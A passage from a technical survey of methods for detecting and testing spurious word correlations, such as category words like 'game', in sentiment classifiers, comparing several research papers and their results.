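Here $N_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor and $K$ is 100. The reference classifier is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a random sample of the original reviews, without the filter. If the tenth neighbor changes from a word with a 55% probability of being positive under $f^*$ to one with a 5% probability, that pair contributes 50 percentage points to the average.

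"Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on the random sample. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases, although it means nearly the same as "movie" and was one of its neighbors before training. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how the model represented "movie" but not "film." The same biased training reduced accuracy to near chance on reviews in which the spurious words appeared but did not correlate with sentiment.

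Real datasets seldom have a perfect correlation, so Chew and colleagues repeated the experiment with bias ratios of 0.8 and 0.9. "Movie" still moved towards negative words and "book" towards positive ones, and the separation became clearer as the ratio rose. Chew and colleagues show this only in two-dimensional plots and give no spurious scores for the weaker biases. "Game", at 99.2%, is close to the ratio in their main experiment, whereas "phone", at 76.5%, falls just below the lowest ratio they tried.

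Chew and colleagues interpret the new neighbors as a loss of meaning, and their remedies limit how far fine-tuning can change the model. That interpretation may be too strong. The last layer feeds the final classification step, and a word given to the model alone is in effect a one-word review, so "movie" and "disappointing" could be neighbors in that layer just because the classifier labels both negative. Earlier layers might still represent the difference between a film and a disappointment, but the analysis does not cover those layers or how the model processes the word within a full review.

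### Tracing an actor's name through the network

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a spurious word through full reviews in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They built their dataset, ActorCorr, by inserting actors' names into film reviews, so they could control how often a name appeared with each label. Such a name is a spurious cue because it does not in itself make a review favorable or unfavorable.

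They measure reliance on the name with the anti-correlated accuracy change, or ACAC. It compares accuracy on the original test reviews with accuracy on the same reviews after the insertion of a misleading name, meaning one that the training data associated with the opposite label. Grunenwald and colleagues, who later used the same dataset, write it as

$$\text{ACAC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{\text{pos},\,\text{neg}\}}\left(\text{Acc}^{(y)}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}^{(y)}_{\text{misleading}}\right).$$

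If misleading names reduce accuracy from 90% to 50% on positive reviews and from 90% to 70% on negative ones, the ACAC is the average drop, 30 percentage points. This average can hide a problem when accuracy changes differently for the two labels. A loss of 20 points on positive reviews and a gain of 20 on negative ones would give an ACAC of zero, even though the name affects many predictions.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find where the name affects the decision. The researcher runs the network on two versions of an input that differ in the feature of interest, here the actor's name, then repeats one run with a single component's output replaced by its output from the other run. The replacement affects later components only along a chosen path. If the prediction changes noticeably, that path carries information about the name.

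The components that stood out were the first feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately, and three attention heads, which move information between positions. Eshuijs and colleagues call these heads 11.2, 10.10 and 10.6, giving the layer number first and then the head number. This suggests that the early layer helps to identify the name and the later heads pass its association with a label on to the prediction. The heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review, so the name can influence the prediction before the reviewer's opinion does.

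Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the heads that responded to the names, and the ACAC fell from 30 to 6 percentage points. This is better evidence than a change in a word's neighbors, because switching off the heads changed the predictions themselves. The remaining 6 points suggest that the names also affect predictions through other parts of the network. An inserted name is easy to trace, however, because the researchers know exactly which word to look for. A topic such as gaming involves many words, and the same few heads may not handle all of them.

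A classifier can also learn such a shortcut when the underlying language model is unchanged. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model DistilBERT fixed and trained only a single linear layer on its output. They inserted actors' names at a rate of 5%, with Morgan Freeman tied to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. The name always matched the label in one part of the training data and matched it 85% of the time in the other. After ordinary training, accuracy was 75.9% on the original reviews, 87.0% with a helpful name and 57.4% with a misleading one, an ACAC of 18.6 points.

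Grunenwald and colleagues caution that some of that effect may come from associations with the two actors that DistilBERT had already learned from other text. A classifier trained on the same reviews without the inserted names would show how much. Since DistilBERT itself did not change, no word's neighbors could have changed either, and every name would have a spurious score of exactly zero. The final layer can learn a shortcut from representations that fine-tuning has not changed, so a low score doesn't rule one out.

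## Deciding which correlated words are spurious

The words that correlate with one label include both "excellent" and "game", and someone has to decide which of them a classifier may use. Researchers have automated parts of this decision, but they disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. The disagreement also affects the automated methods, because people have to supply the correct answers used to train or check them.

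### The case against every single word

Gardner and colleagues argue that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious when the task is to understand language. People understand a sentence by combining its parts, and one part alone is little evidence of what the whole means. "Amazing" can follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

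They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

$$P(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a particular word. A dataset in which 90% of the sentences with "excellent" are positive violates this condition, just as the lean of "game" does in the Amazon data.

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" really is more common in positive film reviews. They attribute this to how reviewers choose words, so a model that learns the correlation has learned about reviewers' habits and not about how words combine into meaning. The word is useful for sorting film reviews accurately, but anyone testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment has to control for it.

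*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing single words is not enough to remove spurious correlations. Its example is a training set of four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorize the pairs and then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good".

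A builder could balance pairs of words, then triples, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable. Readers need default meanings when there is little context, and for a review containing only the word "amazing", the positive default is usually right.

### Informative words that don't affect the label

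Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. A word is informative if the label is more or less likely when the word is present. The label is invariant to a word if replacing that word, and nothing else, never changes the label. In "the pizza was amazing", "amazing" may be informative, and so may "pizza", because reviewers tend to like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

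Eisenstein demonstrates the difference with a small grammar. Each sentence has a target (pizza or sushi), a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective phrase. The grammar picks the target and the sentiment together, with these probabilities:

| Target | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

The share of pizza sentences that are positive is therefore $(1+\alpha)/2$. In the Amazon data, the lean of "phone" corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.53, and the lean of "game", which would take the place of sushi, corresponds to about 0.98. The label depends only on the verb and the adjective, so changing the target doesn't change the label, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A word can thus be highly informative about the label without affecting it.

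A word can also change the opinion without being correlated with the label. The grammar can express a positive opinion directly ("was delicious") or by negating a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"), and it has the same two options for a negative opinion. If it uses negation in exactly half the sentences of each label, "delicious" and "wasn't" are equally common under both labels. Neither word alone helps predict the label, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the opinion.

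Real reviewers rarely use negation that often. If they used it in 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones, 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective would be positive. Almost any natural sample of reviews therefore violates Gardner and colleagues' condition, even if nobody biased the collection.

Eisenstein expects correlations without a causal effect to be less stable, because word frequencies change between settings more readily than word meanings. For example, it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism. This generalization about language is plausible, but it does not follow from the grammar.

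The grammar treats the text as the cause of the label, which fits data where annotators read a text and then label it. In star-rated reviews, however, the opinion causes the text. Eisenstein notes that invariance would then mean that changing the opinion does not change the word. A word generated by the label would fail this test even if it expressed no opinion.

### "Excellent", "game" and "cheap"

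Gardner and colleagues' condition counts both "excellent" and "game" as spurious, while Eisenstein's distinction counts only "game", because replacing it leaves the opinion unchanged. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for repairing a review classifier, and Gardner and colleagues' own remarks about purpose support it. The aim is to classify reviews correctly, and a classifier that ignored "excellent", "terrible" and similar words would do that badly.

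"Cheap" is harder to classify because, like "addictive", it is praise for some products and criticism of others. Suppose it appears in 1,000 sentences about charging cables, 80% of them positive, and in 1,000 about wristwatches, 20% of them positive. Half of the 2,000 sentences are positive, so "cheap" meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. With 3,000 sentences about cables instead, 65% of all the sentences would be positive, and "cheap" would count as an artifact. The balanced dataset does achieve their aim, since a model can only use "cheap" there by combining it with the product.

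"Cheap" is not spurious in either case under Eisenstein's distinction, because replacing it can change the opinion. But the distinction also makes it less clear that the category words are spurious. "A cheap little cable" may be praise and "a cheap little watch" a complaint, so the product affects the label. The pizza grammar is designed to exclude this possibility. Wang and Culotta give a similar example from film reviews, where "joke" is favorable in a sentence about a man who tells funny jokes and unfavorable in "This movie is a joke".

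Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to describe such words. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the chance that the label would change if a random word that fits the context replaced the original.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that have neither the word nor the label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

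A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, which makes it irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, since its effect depends on what it negates. "Cheap" seems closer to "not" than to "game".

Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that this may make every word somewhat spurious, because context can modify any word. In practice, they would accept words with a high probability of sufficiency, which would probably include "excellent". The type of word also affects what a repair can achieve. When they removed an irrelevant punctuation mark from a model's internal representation, accuracy hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they removed a necessary feature.

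Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, want a classifier to rely on each word exactly as much as the word actually affects the label, rather than sorting words into spurious and genuine. An irrelevant word would then have no influence. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in the text of a film review, which can mislead a classifier if the review is negative overall but helps when the rest of the text is ambiguous.

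Most researchers don't apply formal definitions like these. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found very few papers that used causal theory to define "spurious". Researchers more often judged whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held for new data, resembled what a person would use, or caused harm. The rule "game means negative" fails at least the first three of these tests, so the choice of definition matters much less for it than for "cheap" and "8/10".

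### Matching sentences to estimate a word's effect

Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. This is close to Eisenstein's idea of replacing a word and seeing whether the label changes. Asking people to label thousands of edited sentences would be expensive, so they look for existing sentences that resemble the edited ones:

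1. They keep the words with large positive or negative weights in their logistic regression classifier. This gave 366 words for film reviews and 270 for reviews from Amazon's Kindle store.
2. For each sentence with one of these words, they take the five words before it and the five after it, and represent this context with the language model BERT.
3. They find the most similar context in a sentence that doesn't contain the word.
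4. They subtract the matched sentence's label from the original's and average the differences.

With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of word $w$ is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s:\,w \in s}(y_s - y_{s^*}),$$

where $s^*$ is the match for sentence $s$ and $N$ is the number of sentences with the word. For example, a positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing". This pair contributes 2 to the estimate for "refreshing". A sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched one with "under the direction of kevin", and both were positive, so that pair contributes 0 to the estimate for "spielberg".

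Because good matches don't always exist, Wang and Culotta combine this estimate with other features, including how similar the matched contexts are and the word's weight in the original classifier. They use these features to train a second, small classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Two people labeled the training words by hand, with 96% agreement. They labeled 90 words as spurious and 174 as genuine for the film reviews, and 119 as spurious and 100 as genuine for the Kindle reviews.

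The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Words to classify | Trained on words from the same dataset | Trained on words from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The small loss for film reviews suggests that labels from one dataset can help with another. The apparent gain for Kindle may be due to chance, because each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 with only 219 words. Neither Kindle result is accurate enough to replace a person. For instance, the classifier wrongly listed "benefits" among the most clearly spurious Kindle words.

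Wang and Culotta attribute many errors to genuine words that occur too rarely to have good matches. The film classifier also gave more weight to the similarity of the matches (1.3) than to the estimated effect (0.8). It therefore depends partly on how easily a word's context recurs without the word, an indirect sign of whether the word is genuine, as well as on whether the word changes the label.

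The ranking was still useful. Wang and Culotta deleted words from the sentiment classifier's vocabulary in order of their predicted probability of being spurious. AUC rose by up to 20 percentage points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews on sentences where the spurious word pointed to the wrong label. It fell by about 20 points in both datasets on sentences where the word pointed to the right label.

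A sentiment lexicon, a ready-made list of opinion words, would make matching and hand labels unnecessary. Wang and Culotta tried one with 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words, but it worked less well. It did not include "typo", which is a complaint in a Kindle review, and a fixed list cannot handle a word like "joke".

### Adding necessity and sufficiency

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, found that a word's estimated effect on sentiment is smaller when other words in the sentence express the same sentiment. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", replacing "excellent" hardly changes the sentiment because "marvelous" is still positive. In Kindle reviews, the average effect of positive words was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence contained equal numbers of positive and negative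 opinion words, but 0.239 when it contained three more positive words than negative ones. A genuine sentiment word that usually appears alongside similar words can therefore look spurious.

They estimate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a positive label with the word and $p_0$ the probability without it, in the same context. For a positive word, their formulas simplify to

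$$\text{necessity} = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

If "excellent" raises the probability of a positive label from 40% to 90%, its effect is 50 percentage points, its necessity 56% and its sufficiency 83%. If "marvelous" is also present and "excellent" raises the probability only from 80% to 95%, the effect falls to 15 points and the necessity to 16%, but the sufficiency is still 75%. Sufficiency therefore largely corrects for the presence of other positive words, but necessity shrinks along with the effect. Cheng and colleagues remove the words with the lowest values, so they could still remove "excellent" because of its low necessity.

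Each method was used to select as many words as the annotators had labeled spurious, and the methods were compared by the share of selected words that were spurious. With hand-labeled words, the new method raised this share from 31.5% to 46.1% for film reviews and from 37.0% to 41.2% for Kindle reviews. Without them, it reached 39.3% for film reviews and 45.4% for Kindle reviews.

The Kindle results are poor. Picking 119 of the 270 candidate words at random would give about 44% on average, or 54% if only the 219 labeled words were candidates. The method is more clearly better than random selection on film reviews, where random selection would give 25% and 34%, respectively.

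The formulas also require that a word never pushes the label in opposite directions in different contexts. Cheng and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, although they note that "not", "never" and "hardly" may violate it. "Cheap" would violate it too if it were positive on average but lowered the probability of a positive label for watches from 60% to 30%. Its necessity for watches would then be −100%, which is impossible for a probability.

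A more serious difficulty for product reviews is that both methods assume the rest of the sentence accounts for everything else that links the word to the label. In the Amazon sentences, "game" may be the only sign that a sentence comes from the negative-leaning category. If every sentence with "game" were matched to a similar one with "phone", the estimated effect of "game" would be about −1.5, because the average label is −0.98 for "game" and 0.53 for "phone". A genuinely negative word that is five times as common in negative sentences, with matches that lean neither way, would have an estimated effect of only −0.67. Matching would then rank "game" as a stronger expression of dislike than the opinion word.

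Using matches from other sentences about gaming would reduce the problem, but ten words of context are often too few to identify the topic. Someone who knows the product category can restrict the matches to it, but for the Amazon sentences they would first have to recover the category from the original reviews.

### Comparing important words across datasets

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use a second dataset instead of hand labels for training. They reason that "good" and "terrible" should matter in reviews of any kind, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.

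One method measures how much attention a trained BERT classifier gives each word when making a prediction. It averages these scores over a dataset, with a penalty for rare words, and repeats the calculation on data from another domain. The words whose importance differs most between the two datasets become candidates for spurious words. The method was used to compare film reviews with Yelp reviews, and reviews of kitchen products with reviews of electronics.

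This comparison also picks up opinion words specific to one domain, such as "delicious" for restaurants. As a further check, Wang and colleagues replace each candidate with synonyms and measure the change in accuracy. They expect little change for a genuine word, because its synonyms express the same opinion. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive, which suggests that the model had associated "bread" with negative sentiment.

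The synonym check could wrongly treat a category word as genuine if its synonyms are correlated with the same sentiment. If "videogame" were as strongly associated with negative reviews as "game", swapping them would not change the predictions, and "game" would be removed from the list of suspect words. The comparison between datasets can also miss a spurious word if both datasets have the same imbalance. If both drew on the same run of bad game reviews, "game" would look like a stable sign of dislike.

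The results also depend on the settings. Only 56% of the top 50 words remained when the penalty for rare words changed from 4 to 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is an uncertain measure of what a model uses, but another measure, integrated gradients, gave similar precision.

### How many of the detected words are spurious

Chew and colleagues rank the whole vocabulary by spurious score, which measures how much the sentiment of a word's nearest neighbors changes during fine-tuning. This requires no hand labels or second dataset. Because no unbiased reference classifier is available for a real dataset, they judge the neighbors' sentiment with the model they have just fine-tuned, which may have learned the same shortcuts they are looking for.

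Both groups asked three people to judge each top-ranked word. Precision is the share that the judges confirmed as spurious.

| Method and dataset | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, film reviews (SST-2) | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Wang and colleagues, Yelp | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, Amazon kitchen products | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chew and colleagues, film reviews (SST-2) | 60% | 50% | 53% |
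| Chew and colleagues, mixed Amazon reviews | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The perfect score for kitchen products is less surprising given that 78% of the 50 most important words were already spurious before any comparison with electronics, including "utensils" and the brand names "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart". Kitchen and electronics reviewers probably also praise products in similar terms, so subtracting one list from the other leaves mostly product words. Film and restaurant reviews share fewer opinion words.

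The two sets of film results aren't strictly comparable because the judges answered different questions. Wang and colleagues showed judges each word in several sentences and asked whether it determined the sentiment. Chew and colleagues asked whether the word was causally related to the labels, giving "amazing" as an example of a related word and "computer" as an example of an unrelated one.

Their judges classed "not" and "problem" as spurious in film reviews. Joshi and colleagues would call "not" necessary, and deleting it could reverse the meaning of a review. The words confirmed as spurious for Amazon include "flashy" and "average", which can express an opinion, and none of the eight published examples names a product. A stricter definition of spurious would lower the 40% figure by excluding words that a classifier needs.

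Precision also doesn't show how many spurious words a method misses. Wang and colleagues could check this only in a different task, distinguishing surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Earlier researchers had listed 12 gendered words that a model should not use for that task, and nine of them were in the top 50. Nobody has a comparable list for the Amazon reviews.

For a single dataset, reading through the few hundred words most strongly correlated with sentiment is probably more reliable than any of these methods. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on almost every word, while the best automatic ranking of mixed Amazon reviews got half of its top 10 words wrong. Automation is more useful for ordering a long list or suggesting things to check. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, have a language model propose candidate patterns. Whoever reads the list should see each word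 in sentences from several product categories, since "cheap" looks like a simple opinion word in any one of them.

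## Testing by edits whether a model uses a word

An edit test shows whether a trained model uses a word, which word counts and human judgement cannot show. The tester changes the category word in a review without changing the opinion, then records how much the predicted probability moves.

### One review in four versions

If $f(x)$ is the predicted probability that text $x$ is positive and $x'$ is the edited text, the effect of the edit is

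$$\Delta = f(x') - f(x).$$

The naive Bayes classifier described earlier is a convenient first case because its weights are known. In the table, "kettle" is assumed to be evidence for neither label.

| Version | Log odds | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| this game is great | −3.26 | 4% |
| this kettle is great | 1.61 | 83% |
| this phone is great | 2.79 | 94% |
| this is great | 1.61 | 83% |

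Replacing "game" with "kettle" raises the probability of a positive label by about 80 percentage points and reverses the prediction, so the classifier uses "game". Replacing it with "phone" raises the probability by 11 points more because "phone" itself leans positive. Testers should therefore choose a replacement that leans little toward either label, or average over several replacements.

The same swap in "this game is terrible" raises the probability only from 0.2% to 17%, although the log odds change by 4.87 in both sentences. Percentage points understate a word's influence when the other words already make the classifier confident. It helps to also report the change in log odds and to include texts whose opinion contradicts the suspected shortcut.

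The reverse edit keeps "game" and changes "great" to "terrible". This should turn a positive prediction into a negative one, but this classifier labels both versions negative. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowd workers made edits of this kind to film reviews to produce training data.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the first kind of edit an invariance test, because the prediction should stay the same. The test needs no labeled data. When they replaced neutral words in airline tweets with other neutral words, such as "that" with "when", the predicted label changed in 10.2% of cases for both BERT and RoBERTa. For three commercial sentiment services, tested in November 2019, it changed in 9% to 16%. If swapping "game" changes a few labels, that is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the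 word, unless equally small edits to other neutral words in the same sentences change fewer.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped people's names in sentences. On a scale from −1 to +1, their sentiment model scored "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.60. They also put each name from a list of controversial names into 1,000 online comments from each of four sources. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest score averaged 0.36 to 0.42.

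They distinguish this gap from the average signed change that one name causes. With product words, the gap would show how much the choice of product affects the model's predictions, and the signed average would show whether "game" in particular lowers them.

### What can spoil an edit

An edit can accidentally change the opinion a review expresses. If a review calls a product "cheap" or "addictive", changing the product can turn praise into criticism, and a good classifier should then change its prediction. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of comparing someone to Hitler or to Gandhi, where most of the meaning depends on the name.

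In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) guarded against such accidents by having people write and check the edits. Crowd workers changed one aspect of a restaurant review at a time, such as the food or the noise, and five others rated the overall sentiment of each version. This turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. The ratings also give a better standard than expecting no change, because a model's prediction should change about as much as the human ratings do. Editing "game" will usually leave the ratings the same, but editing "cheap" may change them considerably.

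The edited text can also be unnatural. Replacing the noun in "we play this game every weekend" can produce "we play this kettle every weekend", and a model's response to such a sentence is poor evidence of how it handles ordinary reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues had RoBERTa suggest words that fit the context, but someone still has to sort the suggestions, which for "I really … the flight" include both "enjoyed" and "regret".

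When a word has no obvious replacement, omitting it may work better. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) do this with company names in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*. They ask a language model to rate a financial text from 1 to 5, once with the company's name in the instructions and once without it, and compute the difference between the two ratings.

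A third problem is that a language model doing the editing may change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change only the chosen feature. In one experiment, the feature was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should hardly affect the score from the reward model they were testing (a model that scores texts for quality). They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6 before GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and −5.6 afterwards, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points.

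They solve this by rewriting the text a second time to restore its original feature, then comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6 because neither rewrite contains the errors, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of zero. A game review would be rewritten to be about a kettle, then that version would be rewritten to be about a game again, and those two versions would be compared.

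Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects cancel on average if they are equally likely in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. The second condition is doubtful for probabilities, which change less near 0 and 1, and more plausible for log odds. A program that swaps only one word doesn't need the second rewrite.

However, swapping one word leaves the rest of the topic in place. If "game" is changed to "kettle", the review may still mention levels or a controller, which a person reviewing a kettle would not have mentioned. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that even human edits only approximate what the writer would have written if the situation had been different. They instead specify in advance which traits influence which others, and have a language model write the texts from those traits. When they change one trait, the traits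 that depend on it also change, and the model writes the text again from the new traits.

On reviews, this procedure would measure the effect of the topic, whereas swapping a word measures the effect of that word. The two effects can differ greatly if the classifier also uses other topic words, such as "console" and "controller". Toker and colleagues found that some large language models, including GPT-4o, barely reacted to changes in demographic traits such as race in a CV, possibly because developers had trained them not to. Their three datasets don't cover product categories.

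### How UNMASK automates the test

UNMASK, the pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava, runs from finding suspicious patterns to testing and retraining the model without human annotation. GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes patterns that recur but don't seem essential to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that is either true or false for a given text. A line for product reviews might be:

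`any(w in text.split() for w in ['game', 'games'])`

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if necessary. An executable condition gives the same answer every time, so the later stages can reuse it. But it can be too literal: the line above splits the text at spaces, so it misses "game" when a comma follows it, unless the punctuation is removed first.

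The patterns then go through the statistical tests and the replication on held-out data described earlier. Ravuru and Srivastava also merge patterns that tend to occur in the same texts, and rank the remaining patterns by giving equal weight to odds ratio, precision and the share of a label's examples they cover. For MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, these steps reduced 625 proposed patterns to 172 distinct ones, and the ten highest-ranked went on to the next stage.

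For each pattern, the pipeline takes examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. It measures how often the trained model predicts that label anyway, and compares this rate with the rate among examples without the pattern. If a classifier labeled 40% of positive game reviews negative, but only 5% of other positive reviews, we would strongly suspect that it was using "game" as a sign of a negative review. As with the Amazon test set, a sample of 5,000 sentences would contain too few positive uses of "game" for this check.

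All ten MNLI patterns passed, but a higher error rate doesn't prove that a pattern causes the errors, because the examples containing it may have something else in common. In the last test, GPT-4o therefore edits the text to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible. It is told to keep the correct label and not simply substitute a synonym. The code checks whether the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

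A model counts as exploiting a pattern if removing the pattern lowers the probability of the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six, and these classifications were the same in all three training runs. The table shows five of the patterns.

| Pattern in the sentence pair | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT (points) | Exploited by |
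|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

In general, a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model exploits a word, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava treat as evidence of this, supports it only weakly. The average change is almost as large as for negation, and the main difference is that the row has only 27 pairs instead of 421. In the BERT run for which they give full statistics, about 70 pairs with the same average and spread would have been enough for significance. They acknowledge that the test had little power, and "undecided" seems a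 fairer verdict than "not exploited".

The nine confirmed patterns represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three are versions of word overlap and several involve negation. When several patterns occur in one text, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a dataset of online comments. The original label was still correct in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98.

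On the comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, all ten patterns affected both models. Most of the patterns concern religion, race or sexual orientation. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to divide the training comments into groups, balanced the groups, and retrained only BERT's last layer. Accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of label and identity rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

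### No exploited words in film reviews

The results for sentiment were very different. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and on IMDB, a dataset of longer film reviews, and the pipeline selected ten patterns from each. The patterns looked convincing by the usual statistics, with mean odds ratios of 4.94 for SST-2 and 5.14 for IMDB. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough for the edit test, but BERT exploited none of them. Removing a pattern lowered the probability of the label it suggested by an average of 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB, and no individual effect was significant even at the 5% level.

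They then corrected the IMDB model for the eight patterns anyway. Seven of the eight methods they tried kept accuracy on IMDB within half a point of ordinary training. The table shows four sets of results, including accuracy on three datasets that the model had not seen in training.

| Training | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.07% | 87.84% | 91.41% | 78.95% |
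| Last layer retrained on balanced groups (DFR) | 91.85% | 88.99% | 90.66% | 75.28% |
| Penalty on directions linked to the patterns (SCER) | 92.02% | 87.61% | 91.77% | 80.10% |
| Directions linked to the patterns erased (LEACE) | 72.22% | 84.17% | 79.94% | 62.75% |

Some of the small gains and losses may be due to chance, because this part of the work used one model and one training run.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected the edit test to find nothing, since the patterns consisted of opinion words, which correlate with the label because they express the sentiment. The experiment doesn't support the stronger conclusion in their appendix that BERT has learned to ignore these correlations. The edits had to keep the sentiment, so a review that lost "excellent" still had to praise the film in other words. A model that relies heavily on "excellent" and also understands the new wording would give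 almost the same prediction. The 20-point loss after erasing the associated directions suggests that BERT's predictions depend a good deal on what these words convey.

Confident predictions may also have hidden some effects. IMDB reviews average 231 words or word pieces, so one pattern is often a small part of the evidence. If a model initially predicts a 99% probability that a review is positive, an edit can cut the odds from 99:1 to 24:1 but lower the probability by only 3 points, which is not enough to pass the threshold.

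The edit test also does not reliably show that a genuine word is genuine. In the toxicity data, the largest effect came from a pattern of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. These words are arguably as genuine a sign of toxicity as "terrible" is of a bad review. Perhaps the edited comments were milder, or BERT failed to recognize hostility in the remaining words. Either way, a large effect shows only that the model reacts to the edit, so a person still has to decide whether it should.

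The null result is almost no evidence about words like "game" in product reviews. None of the twenty patterns names a topic, and the reviews are all about films, so no product category could be out of balance. "Game" would appear in about 68 of 5,000 Amazon sentences, nearly all negative, and would easily pass the statistical tests if GPT-4o proposed it. An edit could then replace it with "item" without changing the opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't search any product reviews for patterns, and they list topic bias among the things that executable conditions cannot capture. Code can easily check for a single category word, though not for the whole vocabulary of gaming.

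Some evidence suggests that Amazon reviews contain odder cues than the film reviews did. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) fits a separate logistic regression classifier to each product category, using 200,000 reviews with equal numbers of one-star and five-star ratings. It examines the 200 words with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest. Some of these words, such as "problems", seem to predict the opposite sentiment from the one a reader would expect.

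A likely explanation for "problems" is that satisfied customers write "no problems". If so, the word is part of an expression of satisfaction, and replacing it alone would change the opinion, so the tester would have to edit the whole phrase. Since each classifier was trained on only one category, an imbalance between categories can't explain such words, and splitting the data by product would not remove them.

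### Patterns in preference data

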